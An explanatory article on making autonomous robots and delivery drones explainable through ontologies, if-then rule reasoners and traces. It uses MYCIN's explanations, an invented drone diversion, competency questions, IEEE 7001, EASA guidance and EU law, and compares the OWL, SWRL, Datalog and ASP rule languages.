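# Explaining autonomous robots and aircraft with ontology queries and rule traces

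## What ontologies, rules and traces are, and an example

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, with axioms that fix how they connect. Medicine, manufacturing and robotics all have ontologies. Some autonomous robots and aircraft use one while they run, to record facts about their surroundings. A program applies if-then rules to those facts to decide part of what the machine does next, such as which landing pad to use or whether to break off an inspection and recharge. Because people wrote the rules and the facts are in a searchable store, an operator or accident investigator can look up what the machine had on record and follow the rules that fired. Physicians could question a medical advice program in much the same way in the 1970s. Robots are harder to explain this way because the rules determine only part of their behaviour.

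### The basic terms

A concept is a kind of thing, such as Person or LandingPad. A relation links things, as when an object is near a pad. A fact is a statement about a particular thing at a particular time, for example that object o17 is a person. An axiom is a general statement. For example, "Every landing pad is a place" holds for all pads, including any not yet built.

Writers in the field use several names for the same parts of an ontology. *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (Rezende Silva, John and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots that reconfigure themselves during a mission, builds an ontology from concept names (also called "classes"), role names (also called "properties" or "relations") and names of individuals. General statements about concepts go into the terminological box, and facts about individuals go into the assertional box. The doctoral thesis *Foundations of ontology-based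 explainable robots* (Olivares Alarcos, 2024) lists much the same parts and stresses that an ontology is a logical theory. A program can therefore work out what follows from an ontology, which it cannot do with a plain glossary.

A rule is an if-then statement that lets a program add a conclusion when its conditions hold. In the rule language that Rezende Silva and colleagues use, each condition either places a thing under a concept or relates two things. A numerical comparison counts as a relation. An example, roughly in this form, is "If x is a person and x is within 30 m of pad p, then p is occupied."

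The ontology, the rules and the current facts together make up the knowledge base. The reasoner is the program that draws conclusions from it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) treats this combination of stored formal knowledge and a general-purpose inference engine as the core of machine reasoning. A query is a formal question put to the knowledge base or to its stored history. A trace is the record of which facts and rules led to a conclusion or an action. For example, a query for blocked pads might return "pad A", and the trace would show which facts and rules produced that answer.

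Much of this work relies on standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C):

- RDF, the Resource Description Framework, writes each statement as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "o17, type, Person", as W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) sets out.
- OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a logical language for concepts and axioms; Olivares Alarcos notes that its description-logic version is decidable, meaning that a method exists to settle whether any given statement follows.
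- SPARQL is the query language for RDF: in W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the user writes triples with variables in the unknown places and gets back every value that fits.

A triple links only two things, but the statement that o17 is 18 m from pad A involves an object, a pad and a number. W3C notes that RDF can express relations among more than two entities only indirectly. A designer can, for instance, represent the measurement as a separate entity and link the object, the pad and the number to it. An RDF graph is also a static snapshot, so the designer has to add "at 412 s" using further vocabulary or as a label on the whole snapshot. Otherwise, the store records that a person is near a pad but not when.

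The RDF standard does not require a store to draw conclusions either. W3C allows software to make all, some or none of the entailed information available, and does not require it to detect contradictions. Two stores with identical facts can therefore return different results for the query "which pads are blocked?" A store whose reasoner has applied the rules can list the pads inferred to be blocked, while one that holds only stated facts returns an empty list. This difference matters to anyone who queries a machine after an event to find out why it acted as it did.

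### Between the sensors and the motors

Olivares Alarcos separates simple reactive systems, which go straight from sensing to acting, from deliberative ones, which have a reasoning and decision-making stage in between. The knowledge base is part of that stage. Perception software adds information to it, and planning software uses that information.

In the running example from Rezende Silva and colleagues, an underwater vehicle searches for a pipeline, then follows and inspects it. Its ontology lists the six thrusters as individual components and records which ways of moving need them. It also lists three spiral search patterns at different altitudes, each with the minimum water visibility it requires. During the mission, the perception system reports the measured visibility, and the ontology can store a value as coarse as "low". In an extended version of the scenario, the battery must not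 drop below 25%, and the vehicle has to interrupt its work and recharge if the charge reaches a critical threshold.

The rules affect the robot's actions indirectly, through a planner. Before the mission, a translator turns the ontology into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. During the mission, planning software called PlanSys2 keeps a knowledge base in that language, updates it from perception, and uses a planner to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. PlanSys2 then converts the plan into a behaviour tree, a structure of checks and actions that the robot works through. The tree keeps testing each action's preconditions, and a failed precondition triggers replanning.

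Below all this is motor control, which uses fast loops to compare the machine's actual speed or attitude with the target and correct the difference. For a drone with a comparable layout, the division is roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it works on | What reaches the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, sound, voltages | Nothing directly |
| Perception | Images in; labels, confidences and positions out | The outputs, in whatever form the designers admit them |
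| Knowledge base and reasoner | Facts, axioms, rules, conclusions | All of it |
| Planning and execution | Goals, costs, sequences of actions | The plan and its progress, if the designers store them |
| Motor control | Rotor speeds, attitudes, currents | Usually nothing |

Information lost before it reaches the knowledge base is easy to overlook. Suppose a detector scores an image region as 0.62 for "person" and somewhat less for "post". If the designers pass on only the winning label, no query can recover the runner-up, the pixels or the weights of the network that produced both scores. A reflex such as an emergency stop may also run from sensor to motor without using the knowledge base, in which case no rule accounts for the action.

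A knowledge base can also guide perception. *RoboSherlock* (2019) describes a robot perception system that uses KnowRob, a knowledge-processing system for robots that loads OWL ontologies and reasons over the stored facts in the logic programming language Prolog. The perception system's builders added the visual appearance of everyday objects and the abilities of their detection routines to the ontology, so that the system could reason about which routine to run for a given description. The knowledge base does not cover how the routines work internally, and the builders entered the object properties by hand.

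Reasoners make decisions in some of these systems. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a manufacturing system in which OWL reasoners decide how best to reconfigure the plant without human intervention. But evaluations of ontology-based explanation can leave out the layers that the knowledge base cannot reach. In *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot uses an ontology of nearby objects and what one can do with them to work out which change would restore or improve its route. The paper acknowledges that its benchmark models neither uncertainty in perception nor execution on a real robot. Its results therefore apply to the middle row of the table and provide little evidence about the other rows.

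### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a program, built by Stanford researchers in the 1970s, that advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At the weekly research meetings, the group recognised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Between the project's 1973 and 1975 journal articles, Randall Davis changed RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

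Both commands depended on MYCIN working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tried to establish their conditions. An unknown condition became a subgoal with rules of its own, and at the end of such a chain MYCIN prompted the physician for an answer. As it worked, it built a history tree with a node for every goal. Each node listed the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

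*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician typed WHY after MYCIN asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, and it displayed Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions were already established, since the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN explained the next goal up, which was to use the category to find the organism's identity through Rule 003.

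The HOW command moved down the reasoning tree, from a conclusion to the rule or answer that supported it. When the physician asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, the program displayed Rule 027. When the physician asked the same about the gram stain, it displayed the source as the physician's own reply to question 11.

MYCIN generated its English from the rules themselves. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with a template whose blanks the program could fill, so a translation routine could turn any rule into a readable sentence. The best feature of this design is that MYCIN displayed the same rule it ran, so nobody had to write a second, friendlier version that might stop matching the first.

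MYCIN's explanations had a limitation that also affects robots. The explanation routines read the rules but not the code of the rule interpreter, which chose which rule to try and when. Scott and colleagues instead built knowledge of the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, the explanations could have been wrong even with every rule intact. Čyras and colleagues relay a related complaint that traces from the first generation of such systems left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. Members of the MYCIN project also found that the rules didn't state why a conclusion follows from its conditions.

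The names of MYCIN's two commands, WHY and HOW, can mislead a modern reader. WHY meant "why do you need this piece of information?", while HOW gave the rules and facts beneath a conclusion. An operator who asks why a drone turned away from its pad mostly wants the kind of answer HOW gave. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, a history of the subject, report a later usage in which "why" explanations justify a conclusion and "how" explanations trace the system's mechanical functioning.

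### Logical reasons and physical causes

MYCIN printed advice, and a physician decided whether to act on it. A robot has to turn its conclusion into a movement, which introduces a second sense of "why".

A logical reason is a relation between statements. Under W3C's definition, one graph entails another if every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. For example, if a pad is occupied whenever a person is within 30 m of it, and o17 is a person 18 m from pad A, then it follows that pad A is occupied. This conclusion follows from the statements whether or not any program computes it, and whether or not o17 really is a person.

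A physical cause is an event that brings about a later movement. The drone banks because two rotors sped up, and they sped up because the flight controller received a new destination. The reasoner is a running program, so its deriving "divert to pad B" is also an event. If all goes well, that event leads to the command, and the derivation both justifies the movement and helps cause it. A good trace records the derivation that took place, not just statements from which the conclusion would follow.

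A drone's behaviour can also have a cause that is not a reason in its knowledge base. If a gust pushes the drone two metres sideways, a search of the knowledge base for a reason will find nothing, or something irrelevant. The problem is harder to detect when the knowledge base contains a reason that matches what the drone did but didn't cause it. Suppose the reasoner concludes that the drone should go to pad B, a software fault loses the command, and a low-battery routine in the flight controller independently picks pad B as the closest place to land. The knowledge base now contains a sound reason for landing at pad B, but that reason played no part in the landing. To tell this flight from a normal one, an investigator needs a record of which commands the flight controller received and when, and a knowledge base does not hold that unless somebody arranged for it.

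### The drone that diverted

In this invented example, a delivery drone is due to land at pad A. At 412 s, its records contain the following, with battery use in percentage points of charge.

| Item | Value at 412 s |
|---|---|
| Planned destination | Pad A |
| Battery | 31% |
| Cost of flying to base | 24 points |
| Cost of flying to pad B | 9 points |
| Landing reserve | 10 points |
| Camera label for object o17 | Person, confidence 0.62 |
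| Distance from o17 to pad A | 18 m |
| Status of pad B | Recorded as clear |

Five rules apply:

- R0: a label with a confidence of at least 0.5 becomes a fact.
- R1: a person within 30 m of a pad makes the pad occupied.
- R2: an occupied pad is blocked.
- R3: a destination is reachable if the battery covers its cost plus the landing reserve.
- R4: if the planned pad is blocked, divert to the nearest reachable destination recorded as clear.

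R0 connects the rules to perception, and R4 connects them to planning. The other three rules only add conclusions to the knowledge base. In this example, the rules lead to the conclusions that pad A is blocked and that the drone can't reach base on 31% battery, so it diverts to pad B.

The object was a coat on a fence post.

Every rule fired as intended, and each conclusion followed from the recorded facts, but one of those facts was false. A program that read the rules back in MYCIN's manner would tell the operator something very close to "It diverted because there was a person near pad A", which is wrong. The correct answer is "It diverted because the knowledge base contained the fact that o17 was a person, which came from a camera label with a confidence of 0.62." Given the first answer, the operator would look for a trespasser instead of a fault in the detector.

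The trace can also lose the confidence score of 0.62. MYCIN attached a number to its conclusions, so the physician could see that the evidence for a category stood at 0.8. R0 turns a scored label into a fact without a score. From R1 onwards, the rules treat a person detected at 0.62 the same as one detected at 0.99, and the trace shows the same certainty for both unless the designers keep the original label beside the fact. The diversion can still be a reasonable decision, because a company may well prefer a drone that occasionally diverts when it mistakes a coat for a person to one that lands next to a person detected at 0.62.

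## Deciding which questions must be answerable, and for whom

A designer has little reason to store the camera's score of 0.62 with the fact that o17 is a person unless someone will ask about it. But nobody can add the score, the time of each measurement or the version of the rules in use after the flight. Designers should therefore list the questions, and who will ask them, before anyone writes a concept or a rule.

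### Who asks, and how long they can wait

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups the people who need explanations by role in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, Concept Paper Issue 02. It covers developers, certification authorities, people who work with the system in operation (such as pilots) and people who analyse afterwards what it did (such as maintenance staff and safety investigators). How soon an explanation has to arrive depends on who needs it, roughly as follows for the delivery drone:

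| Person | Typical question | Time available | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in flight | Where is it going, and should I step in? | Seconds | New destination, main reason, anything doubtful about that reason |
| Maintenance engineer | Is a sensor or a program at fault? | Hours or days | Detector scores, software and rule versions, similar events on other flights |
| Certifier | What will it do in situations nobody has flown yet? | Months, before approval | All rules and axioms, operating limits, test results |
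| Accident investigator | What did it have on record, and what did it do next? | Months, after the event | The full timed record, including commands that reached the flight controller |

EASA expects developers, certifiers and investigators to want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, and end users to want explanations suited to the current operation. That seems right about the amount of detail, but certifiers and investigators need different material. An investigator asks about one flight, and a good log of that flight may be enough. A flight log alone is almost no use to a certifier, who asks about flights that haven't happened and so needs the rules in a form that somebody can run on hypothetical facts.

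The explanation should include the doubtful parts even when the operator has only a few seconds. If the operator can override the diversion, the score of 0.62 is the item most likely to make them look at the camera picture first.

### Five kinds of question

Most of these people's questions are versions of "what?", "why?", "why not?", "what if?" or "what did you know then?" Answering a "what" question, such as "Where is the drone going?", requires only the current facts. Answering "why?" also requires the trace, which shows which facts the rules used. To answer "why not?", the system must have kept the options it rejected and the condition each one failed. To answer "what if?", it needs a reasoner that can run again on altered facts without changing the real knowledge base.

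"What did you know then?" is easy to confuse with "What was true then?" Suppose the ground crew reports at 500 s that o17 has been a coat all along, although the knowledge base listed it as a person at 412 s. A query about what o17 was at 412 s should now return "coat", while a query about what the knowledge base contained at 412 s should still return "person". Database designers can keep the two answers apart by storing both when each fact holds and when the database received it. If the new report overwrites the old label, both queries return "coat", and the diversion appears to have had no reason.

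One English sentence can also express several questions. An operator who asks "Why did it go to pad B?" may want to know why the drone left pad A, or why it didn't return to base. The designers have to find out which alternative operators have in mind, and the easiest way is to ask some of them.

*A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the operator's question. It proposes an ontology of explanations that aviation specialists can use to specify what an explanation must contain. This ontology is separate from any that the drone uses to represent pads and people. The *explanandum* is the aspect of the system's output that the operator wants explained, the *explanans* is the set of facts that explains it, and a discourse relation connects the two. These relations come from discourse theory, where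 they logically connect the parts of a text.

On this account, an explanation succeeds only if the explanans, the statements offered as the explanation, bears the right relation to what it explains. "The battery was at 31%" is true, but it is a poor answer to "Why did the drone leave pad A?" because the battery level only ruled out the base. The explanans is also typically true, which rules out the false answer "There was a person near pad A".

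Bernard and colleagues say the purpose of an explanation is to make the user accept or better understand what is being explained, but these aims can conflict. An operator who learns that the "person" label scored only 0.62 understands the diversion better and may be less willing to accept it. A specification for a safety system should count that explanation as a success.

### Competency questions for the drone

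Ontology engineers turn such needs into competency questions, a term that Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox introduced in the 1990s for questions that a finished ontology must be able to answer. A competency question is a requirement at the start of the project and a test at the end, so it has to be more exact than the operator's wording. The designer specifies the event and moment in question, the form of the answer, and the correct answer in a known case. Here are five competency questions for the drone, with the answers expected for the diversion at 412 s.

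| Kind | Competency question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the drone's destination just after time t, and what was the planned one? | Pad B; the plan was pad A |
| Why | Which facts and rules led to the change of destination at time t? | R0 to R4; camera label "person" at 0.62; o17 18 m from pad A; pad B reachable and recorded as clear |
| Why not | Which conditions of R4 did destination d fail at time t? | For base: not reachable, since it needed 34% battery and the drone had 31% |
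| What if | If fact f had had value v at time t, which destination would the rules have given? | With a label score of 0.45 for o17: pad A |
| What did you know then | What did the knowledge base contain about object o at time t, and where did each item come from? | Person, from the camera, at 0.62; 18 m from pad A |

Writing out the expected answers exposes two gaps in the example. R4 sends the drone to the nearest reachable destination recorded as clear, but the records give each flight's battery use, not its distance, so nobody can check that pad B was the nearest. They also give pad B's status but not the base's. With 40% battery, the base would have been reachable, but an investigator still couldn't tell whether it qualified under R4. The distances and the base's status are easy to add to the record at this stage.

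The specification for the "what if" answer should state that the answer covers only one decision and does not forecast the rest of the flight. With a score of 0.45, R0 would not have turned the label into a fact, and the drone would have kept pad A as its destination at 412 s. But a second later, another camera frame might have scored 0.55 and caused the same diversion.

Lists of competency questions tend to fail when developers write down what the system can already answer. One sign of this is a test set in which the correct answer is never "unknown". Suppose a query for people near pad B returns nothing. Either a camera recorded an empty pad or no camera was pointed at it. Under the open-world assumption, the convention that what is not stated is unknown, the empty result doesn't show that the pad is clear, but a hurried operator will probably read it that way. Developers can fix the test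 set by including cases that deliberately omit facts, writing "unknown" as the expected answer in advance, and rerunning the tests after every change to the ontology. Operators and investigators from outside the team can draw on past incidents to add questions that developers are unlikely to think of.

The list should include some questions that the knowledge base can't answer, such as "Why did the detector give a coat a score of 0.62 for 'person'?" Beside that question, the designers should write either where an engineer will look instead, for example the stored image and the detector's test results, or that nobody will be able to answer it.

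### The levels in IEEE 7001

The closest thing to such a list in a published standard is IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE. It grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5 separately for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In outline, the levels for users are:

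1. The user has a manual with general principles and examples of expected behaviour.
2. The user has interactive training material and can rehearse with the system virtually.
3. The user can request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done.
4. The user can request an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The user receives a continuous explanation that adapts to their needs and the context.

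Level 3 corresponds to the "why" question for the drone, and level 4 to a form of "what if". For investigators, the levels depend on how much of the system's inputs, outputs and decisions a recorder keeps. Each group is graded separately, so a drone could reach level 4 for its operators while recording nothing for investigators. Buyers can use the standard to specify the level they want for each group, and assessors can use it to grade an existing machine. IEEE 7001 also includes bystanders, whom the table of four roles leaves out. Bystanders have no login, but someone near pad A who sees a drone turn away may reasonably want to know why.

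### What EASA has published

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Operational explainability is for end users at work, and should help them trust the system, anticipate its behaviour and understand its actions. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need to connect inputs with outputs, find errors and biases, and investigate accidents. EASA treats data recording as a further capability that supports continuous safety monitoring and investigations.

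Issue 02 covers only machine learning. In it, EASA notes that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based methods because of high safety standards, but it leaves those methods to later issues. The guidance is therefore relevant to the drone's camera detector but not to R1 to R4. The detector is a realistic case, since *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 presentation by Waller, lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI for drones.

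EASA's concept papers are not binding on their own, and EASA states that Issue 02 is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. But EASA can apply the material to an individual certification project through special conditions, which are extra requirements that the manufacturer of a particular product must meet. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already doing this with its first two concept papers.

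Formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a trade notice from Avionics and Testing Innovations, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrid systems and generative AI for a future extension. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

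The NPA also covers systems only up to Level 2 of EASA's scale of automation. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a Level 1 system supports a person's decisions, a Level 2 system can decide and act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. A drone that diverts while an operator watches and can override it at any moment fits Level 2. If the same drone diverts with nobody watching, it is at Level 3, and the NPA excludes it both because it uses rules and because it is too autonomous. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the view of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority.

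### Whether five rules count as AI

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper would fill both gaps by adding symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3. EASA (2026) published the draft on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. Symbolic AI is another name for what EASA calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Waller defines these as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and includes expert systems and deductive engines. The drone's reasoner fits that definition.

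Conventional software also contains if-then rules, so it matters how EASA distinguishes it from a knowledge-based system. The most direct account is second-hand, from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03. According to the essay, people write every rule of a traditional program into the code and can trace it fully, whereas a knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences, so EASA wants additional assurance. The evidence for a knowledge-based system then concerns the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the knowledge base as well as the code. Issue 02 supports this reading, since EASA says there that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified.

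If a programmer writes the five rules as if-statements in the flight software, they are conventional code. If a reasoner applies them to an ontology, they are probably knowledge-based AI. The drone diverts to pad B in both cases, and the difference appears when somebody changes the ontology. Suppose the detector can also label pad attendants, and an engineer adds the axiom that every attendant is a person. An attendant waiting for a parcel 10 m from the pad now makes it blocked, and the drone flies away. Nobody wrote a rule that attendants block the pad. It follows from the new axiom together with R1 and R2, so reading the rules one at a time won't reveal it.

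The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined for executing operations automatically, but includes knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. The drone is a borderline case because people wrote all five of its rules, but a reasoner infers from them. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 favour inclusion, since they give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, and MYCIN was one of those. A manufacturer would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the drone's use of rules to keep it out of scope.

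According to mefby, EASA also accepts that engineers can't trace the behaviour of such systems to requirements in the usual way. Instead, the applicant declares the conditions that the system can handle and shows that it operates within them. This is useful before approval, but it would do little to explain the drone's behaviour at 412 s. A coat on a fence post in daylight is well within any sensible set of operating conditions, so checking them would find nothing wrong. The trace, however, would lead an engineer to the camera label.

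For Level 3, mefby also describes a proposal to let an independent oversight system replace the human who is watching. The "operator in flight" would then be another program. It could still need answers to the first two competency questions, but in a form it can process rather than in sentences.

### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and three of its duties for high-risk systems are relevant here. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able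 to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

These duties don't yet apply in general. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law.

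Most of the Act's articles don't apply directly to unmanned aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. Section 2 includes Articles 12, 13 and 14, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. The duty to keep logs for at least six months is in Section 3, so Article 108 doesn't carry it over. How long a drone company must keep its records will depend on the aviation rules.

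For ground robots, the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest of these texts to requiring a trace. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with some autonomy, its control system must make it possible to record data on how its software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year after collection. A separate provision requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

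Both provisions are narrow. The records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so neither provision gives an injured worker or the robot's operator a right to see them. Whether a robot with a fixed set of rules has "self-evolving" logic is debatable, because the Regulation doesn't define the term. The Regulation also excludes aircraft as means of transport, so it wouldn't cover the delivery drone in flight.

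| Text | Status in October 2026 | Does it cover the drone's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Voluntary standard | Yes, whatever the technique |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance; can bind one project through special conditions | No, machine learning only |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | No, machine learning only |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Very probably, as symbolic AI |
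| AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Only through future aviation rules |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding law; applies from January 2027 | No, but it may cover a ground robot |

The aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE plan to publish further guidance, the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's workshop slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026). ISO/IEC (2025) have already published a technical specification, TS 6254, that describes ways to meet the explainability needs of different stakeholders.

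The two binding laws don't require an ontology or a rule trace, and IEEE 7001 doesn't prescribe a technique. Issue 02 and NPA 2025-07 don't cover knowledge-based systems, and neither EASA's announcement of Issue 03 nor mefby's account mentions a required format. A manufacturer could plausibly meet a general logging duty with a file of timestamps, sensor readings and commands. That file would answer the first of the five competency questions and perhaps part of the last. If a drone company or its customers want the other questions answered, they will have to write those questions into the specification themselves.

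## Writing the ontology and the rules

A builder can work out from the competency questions that the drone's knowledge base has to hold pads, people, distances, battery use, times and sources. The builder still has to choose whose concepts to use and which logical language to write the rules in, and the language can change what the drone does when a fact is missing. The builder also needs somewhere to record the reason for each rule, because an investigator often needs it even though the reasoner never uses it.

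### Whose concepts to use

Ontology engineers rarely define every concept from scratch. *A review and comparison of ontology-based approaches to robot autonomy* (Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues, 2019) sorts ontologies by how general they are. An upper ontology covers notions that apply almost anywhere, such as object, event and quality. A reference ontology defines the general terms of a discipline, a domain ontology covers a narrower field, and an application ontology contains what one product needs. LandingPad could go in a domain ontology if several delivery firms shared it, but the 30 m limit in R1 belongs to one company's application.

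DUL (DOLCE+DnS Ultralite) is an upper ontology that several robotics projects build on. It separates objects from events. An object such as pad A is wholly present at any moment, although it can change, while an event such as the diversion unfolds over time. The distinction is useful for a drone because most questions after a flight are about events, and an engineer can record each event's participants, start and end. DUL has no concepts for batteries, rotors or landing pads.

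IEEE 1872-2015 is a standard set of ontologies for robots. Zaki's *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications* describes its contents as generic concepts, key robotics terms with definitions and relationships, and a method for adding more. IEEE 1872.2, published in 2022, extends the standard with concepts and design patterns for autonomous robots. Zaki reports that "some projects" have used the core ontology, but cites only two. Rezende Silva and colleagues give the IEEE standard as one reason to model robots in OWL, but they built their own ontology on TOMASys, an academic ontology that already described components and alternative designs.

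KnowRob has a better record of running on machines. In *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (Crespo, Barber and colleagues, 2018), a TurtleBot that was asked for somewhere to work drove to the office, because the ontology placed a computer there and listed "work" among the computer's uses. Newer household projects combine DUL with SOMA, an ontology of everyday activities from KnowRob's developers. *Bridging Bots* (2025) takes the actions that objects allow from SOMA, but these actions, such as opening, holding and picking up, are of little use for a delivery drone.

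*Onto4drone*, by Moraitou, Kotis and colleagues, is the best-documented drone ontology, but it was made to describe flights that photograph heritage sites, such as a petrified forest on Lesbos. It reuses DUL and adds concepts for missions, flights, cameras and recording events. It has no concept for a landing pad or a battery, and it classes search and rescue as a military event. Latitude, longitude and speed are stored as text, so a program that compares speeds alphabetically would treat 9 as greater than 24. The licence field still contains a placeholder address, so a company would have to clarify the licence terms before using the ontology.

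Aviation ontologies mostly describe air traffic. Eurocontrol has the AIRM ontology and NASA has ATMOnto, and they differ partly because European and US regulations differ. In *Ontological Airspace-Situation Awareness for Decision System Support*, Insaurralde and Blasch (2024) describe another, built to warn controllers and pilots of possible collisions. They tested it in a park, where a radio-controlled aeroplane stood in for an airliner and two quadcopters for intruders. They reported that practitioners and industry had not yet adopted aviation ontologies.

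The delivery drone's ontology should probably take the distinction between objects and events from DUL and a few robot terms from IEEE, with the rest written from scratch. Importing a whole ontology saves little work if somebody has to review hundreds of concepts that no rule uses.

### Which language to write in

The languages differ in what they can express and in how long a reasoner may need. Worst-case complexity describes how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, on the hardest inputs. Polynomial growth is usually manageable, but exponential growth can make a problem too slow for any computer to solve. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues consider undecidable languages unsuitable for use at run time, because a query might never return an answer.

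OWL 2 DL is the full decidable version of OWL, and OWL 2 EL is a restricted version for large concept hierarchies. SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if-then rules to OWL. Datalog is a rule language for databases, and Prolog is a general programming language based on rules. Answer set programming (ASP) computes complete sets of conclusions that fit the given rules, which can have exceptions.

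| Language | Worst case | Arithmetic | Time | What "not" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | Doubly exponential | Thresholds on single values, no sums | Designer adds it | Provably false |
| OWL 2 EL | Polynomial | No thresholds or sums | Designer adds it | Provably false, and only in limited forms |
| OWL with SWRL | Undecidable, unless rules apply only to named things | Sums and comparisons | Times as ordinary values | Provably false |
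| Datalog | Polynomial in the number of facts, for fixed rules | In most implementations | Times as ordinary values | Not derivable, in common extensions |
| Prolog | May never finish | Full | Times as ordinary values | Not derivable |
| ASP | Exponential in all known methods | Mostly whole numbers | Usually numbered steps | Either, as the author chooses |

OWL 2 DL can express the drone's rules R0, R1 and R2, with some effort, because they need only thresholds and links between things. SWRL can express R3 but OWL 2 DL can't, because R3 adds the landing reserve to the energy needed to reach a destination and compares the sum with the energy left in the battery. R4 selects the *nearest* eligible destination, so the reasoner has to establish that no other eligible one is nearer. That requires a "not" that treats anything unproven as false. OWL and SWRL don't have one, since a new pad could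 overturn the conclusion.

Rezende Silva and colleagues faced both difficulties in their system, PLANTA. Their SWRL rules rank alternative designs in pairs, and the planner picks a usable design that no other usable design beats. As far as they know, no planner supports both derived conclusions and numbers, so their translator turns each number into a symbol and lists which symbols stand for smaller values. A drone built this way could look up that 31 is less than 34, but it couldn't add 24 and 10 to get 34. Another program would have to do the addition, and the trace would start from 34 without showing the 24 and 10.

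ASP has attracted drone researchers because it handles exceptions well. Most ASP solvers first write out every rule for every possible combination of objects, which quickly becomes unmanageable. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) instead uses a solver that works backwards from a query, much as MYCIN did, and returns the reasoning steps with the answer. Its sample rule defines a location as unsafe if it is on fire and in a no-fly zone, so a burning field outside every no-fly zone is not unsafe. Treating either condition alone as unsafe would take two separate rules. The solver accepts both versions, so it takes a test case like the burning field to reveal the difference.

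Size is still a problem with the backward method. *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2025), which uses the same solver, reports that the number of facts grows exponentially for a simulated world of any reasonable size, and that generating answer sets becomes intractable. Continuous time also requires the event calculus, a formal way of stating which events start and end each condition.

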